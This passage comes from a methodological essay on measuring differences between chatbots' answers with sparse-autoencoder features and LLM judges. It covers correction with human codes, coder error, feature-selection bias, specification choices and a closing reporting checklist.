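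In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) build this kind of adjustment into the search for features. They start from HypotheSAEs, the method that selects features with a regression and labels them. Before the regression, they group documents by the covariate and subtract each group's average from every feature value and from the outcome. If a yes-or-no feature is active on 40% of long answers, a long answer gets the value 0.6 when the feature is active and −0.4 when it isn't. The regression then uses only differences within groups. They also give more weight to rare groups so that common ones don't dominate.

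They tested this on summaries of US congressional bills with planted differences between two collections. In the hardest setting, where the relevant topics were rarest in one collection, ordinary selection averaged 0.39 and their method averaged 0.73 on GPT-4.1's rating, from 0 to 1, of how closely the recovered differences matched the planted ones. The method assumes that a difference has the same direction in every group. When they planted differences that reversed between two time periods, the only version that worked was one that lets each feature have a separate effect in each group. A researcher would need that version if B hedged more than A in short answers but less in long ones.

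Their covariates were topics and dates, not length, which is harder to control for. If a chatbot's answers are long because it adds caveats, holding length constant would remove part of the real difference in hedging. And if a feature is active more often on long answers, someone has to read those answers to find out whether they contain more hedges or more false alarms, because a regression cannot separate the two.

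### Correcting counts with human codes

The most dependable approach is to draw a random sample of each chatbot's answers, have people code them without knowing which chatbot wrote each one, and use their codes to correct the feature's count. Studies still rarely do this. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reviewed communication studies that used automated classifiers and found that they largely ignored classification errors, although even highly accurate classifiers can bias later results.

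Suppose the feature is active on 21.5% of 10,000 answers from B. People code a random 400 of the 10,000 and find hedging in 48. The feature is active on 38 of those 48 answers and on 53 of the other 352. So in the sample, people find hedging in 12% of answers, and the feature is active on 22.75%.

The main correction methods can all take the form

$$\hat{t} = h + \lambda\,(p - p_h)$$

where $h$ is the share that people coded as hedged, $p_h$ is the feature's share in the same sample, and $p$ is its share in all the answers. In this case $p_h$ is slightly higher than $p$, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a few too many hedged answers, so the estimate should be a little lower than 12%. The methods differ in the weight $\lambda$ that they give to this evidence:

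| Method | λ | Estimate | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human codes alone | 0 | 12.0% | 1.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 0.39 | 11.5% | 1.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, original | 1 | 10.8% | 1.9 |
| Misclassification correction | 1/J = 1.56 | 10.1% | 2.8 |

*Misclassification correction* is the Rogan–Gladen formula with error rates estimated from the sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it because the share of texts with the property can differ between the human-coded texts and the texts under study. The correction requires only that sensitivity and specificity be the same in both sets. That makes it attractive for reusing old human codes, but sensitivity and specificity may differ between chatbots, so a researcher comparing chatbots should estimate them from each chatbot's own answers.

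*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the feature's count and adds the average difference between the human codes and the feature's codes. This difference must be the same, on average, in the sample and in the remaining answers, which random sampling from each chatbot ensures. The tuned version, PPI++, chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and relies mostly on the human codes if the feature is poor.

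*Design-based supervised learning*, which Egami and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, relies on knowing how likely each answer was to enter the sample. In its simplest form, it replaces the feature's code $\hat{y}_i$ for answer $i$ with

$$\tilde{y}_i = \hat{y}_i + \frac{r_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the human code, $\pi_i$ is the chance of sampling the answer, and $r_i$ is 1 if people coded it and 0 otherwise. In the example, $\pi_i$ is 0.04. A sampled false alarm gets the value $1 + 25 \times (0 - 1) = -24$, which looks absurd for one answer but stands in for 25 answers of its kind. The average over all 10,000 answers is 10.8%, the same as with the original prediction-powered method.

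The design-based method is more useful when the sampling is uneven, for example when the researcher has people code more of the answers that activate the feature. Researchers can also use the corrected values as the outcome in a regression, with the chatbot and answer length as predictors. Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 text-coding tasks and found low bias and confidence intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should. The method requires all the texts from the start, so it wouldn't cover answers from a chatbot version released later.

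Judging by the standard errors in the table, the tuned method improves on the human codes alone by about as much as another 120 human codes would, and the other two methods are less precise than the human codes alone. Lee and colleagues calculated that, even with an unlimited supply of machine codes, misclassification correction beats the human codes alone only if the machine codes are accurate enough. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for a property found in half the texts. For a property found in 10%, their formula implies about 93%. None of the seven LLM judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough.

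In Fiedler's biology case, using separate error rates for each model avoided a confidently wrong answer, but with one judge the interval for Gemma's lead ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was ahead. PPI++ gave the right direction but overstated the lead at about 14 or 15 points. A very poor feature would cause similar problems.

The human-coded sample also needs to be large enough to compare error rates. With 400 codes for each chatbot and hedging in about 10% of answers, there are only around 40 hedged answers from each. The 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity then extends about 18 percentage points either side of the estimate, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the sensitivities are equal. In Fiedler's mathematics comparison, the judges' $J$ values for the two models did not differ significantly, but the shared correction still wrongly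 favoured one model when the two were practically tied.

### Errors in the human codes

All of these methods treat the human codes as correct. If coders miss some hedges and see others that aren't there, the corrected estimate will include their mistakes. For example, if coders have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, they will find hedging in 11.7% of answers when the true share is 10%. Coding more answers would only bring the estimate closer to 11.7%.

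If coders make errors equally often on both chatbots, the errors only shrink the measured difference, as a feature's errors would. In this example, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.7. But coders can make different errors on different chatbots. They might overlook a hedge in the middle of a long answer, or read a polite chatbot as less certain. Removing the chatbots' names does not prevent this. In Parikh's study, coders disagreed sharply with the codebook's author about one company's models.

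Coding errors are harder to notice when the feature makes the same mistakes as the human coders. If coders label "may" in a food-safety warning as hedging, contrary to the codebook, and the feature also activates on it, the false alarm is recorded as a correct activation, and the estimated specificity is too high.

At least two people should therefore code the sample, and the researcher should calculate their agreement separately for each chatbot. Repeating the correction with each person's codes also helps. If one coder finds hedging in 48 of B's 400 answers and another finds it in 36, any estimate that uses the original prediction-powered method shifts by three points. That shift is larger than the estimate's standard error of 1.9 points, and running the feature on more answers would not reduce the shift.

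### Choosing features by the size of the gap

So far the researcher has started with one feature, but in model diffing, researchers usually rank all of an SAE's features and report those with the largest gaps. This exaggerates the gaps. If two identical chatbots, A and B, each gave 1,000 answers, and 65,536 features were each active on 10% of answers, the gap for any one feature would typically be about 1.3 points by chance. If the features were independent, the largest gap in A's favour would be around 5.8 points, and the 200th largest would be about 3.7. Ranking also exaggerates real differences, because a feature is more likely to rank near the top if chance has increased its gap.

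The usual remedy is to choose the features using one set of answers and measure the gaps on another. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement in the Age of AI*, a lecture for economists, recommend the same separation for any category that a researcher finds by exploring data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a study of what features do inside a model, splits the data three ways, using 60% to train the SAE, 20% to interpret the features and 20% to test them. A researcher comparing chatbots should split by prompt, so that answers to the same question don't end up in both sets.

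Measuring a gap again on new answers removes the part that came from chance, but not the part that came from differential error. A search for the largest gaps tends to find features whose error rates differ a lot between the chatbots. For example, if a feature gives false alarms on tables and only one chatbot uses them, the gap will reappear in every new set of answers. A replicated gap shows that the feature is more active on one chatbot's answers, but human codes are still needed to show that the feature's label correctly describes the difference.

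Researchers can also control how many of their selected features are false discoveries. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) gives each feature an artificial copy called a *knockoff*. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the real features, but carry no extra information about the outcome. The method keeps features that predict the outcome clearly better than their copies. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, it selected 129 of the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M as helping to tell positive from negative film reviews.

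A feature can fail the test because the sample is too small or because a similar feature already provides the same information, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow. Keeping only the most active features before the test would also exclude many that respond to rare properties, such as harmful advice. Passing the test shows only that a feature predicts the outcome, not that its label is right.

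### Choices that can change the result

Researchers can also get an exaggerated result by trying several ways of measuring one property. Two reader models, three layers, four features labelled "hedging" and three thresholds give 72 ways to count hedging. Schwitter, Bach and Klamm (2026) warn in *Text as Data and Causal Inference in Sociology* that, with so many options, researchers may be tempted to keep trying until one gives the expected or a significant result.

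The choice of activation threshold can change what a count measures as well as how accurate it is. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature whose strongest activations are about nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones seem to concern international conflict more broadly. Another feature is most active on the Space Shuttle, but its weaker activations include other uses of "shuttle" and the aircraft carrier *USS Enterprise*. Raising the threshold on such a feature narrows what it counts. If model A often hedges mildly and model B hedges rarely but strongly, A could have the higher hedging count at a low threshold and B at a high one.

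The best evidence about how much such choices matter comes from language models used as coders. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science with 18 language models and several wordings of each prompt. They used the codes to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are further to the right on economics than another's, and compared the conclusions with those from the original labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models for about half. In most of these errors, the analysis missed a real effect.

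By deliberately choosing among the models and prompts, the team could produce a statistically significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, and reverse the direction of 68.3% of the true effects. Results close to the threshold for significance were the most likely to be wrong. Prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong result, so careful prompting offers little protection.

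Current language models code text better than the ones in that study, which should lower the risk of accidental errors. Nobody appears to have done a similar study with SAE features. I expect the risk to be at least as high, because a researcher choosing among features has more options than one choosing among prompts, and the features are often less accurate.

In Baumann and colleagues' tests, using 100 human codes and no machine codes kept the false positive rate at around 10%, compared with 30–40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and machine codes. Correction methods, including the design-based one, brought false positives down to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. A researcher who corrects the counts and finds no difference between two chatbots may just have too few human codes to detect one.

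It is best to make these choices using separate pilot answers and record them before comparing the chatbots. The researcher can then repeat the comparison with the other reasonable combinations of choices. If B hedges more in 70 of the 72 combinations, the result probably doesn't depend on one particular choice, though all 72 could still share the same mistake.

### What to report

Fiedler ends with a checklist for studies that use LLM judges, and most of it applies to features. Together with the problems of selection and choice, it suggests that a comparison of chatbots should report the following:

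| What to state | The error it exposes |
|---|---|
| The coding rule and the unit, as they stood before the comparison | A definition that shifted to fit the result |
| The reader model, SAE, layer, feature number, pooling rule and threshold, with every alternative tried | A result that depends on one convenient combination |
| How many features the search covered, and which answers it used | Gaps exaggerated by selection |
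| Answer lengths, languages and formats for each chatbot, and any answers left out | False alarms or misses that come from these differences |
| Sensitivity and specificity for each chatbot, with intervals and the number of human codes | Differential error |
| Agreement between the human coders for each chatbot | Human mistakes that the correction would reproduce |
| Shares before and after correction, the method, and whether the chatbots shared error rates | A shared correction that creates or widens a gap |
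| An interval for the difference that allows for chance in both the answers and the human codes | Too much confidence in a small gap |

Few studies will manage all of this for every feature. Birkenmaier and colleagues advise researchers to explain why they left out any recommended check, which at least lets readers see what remains uncertain. When the checks go badly, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the correction that gives the most favourable number. With only the raw rates of 12.5% and 21.5%, a researcher could say that the feature is active on more of B's answers, but not that B hedges more.
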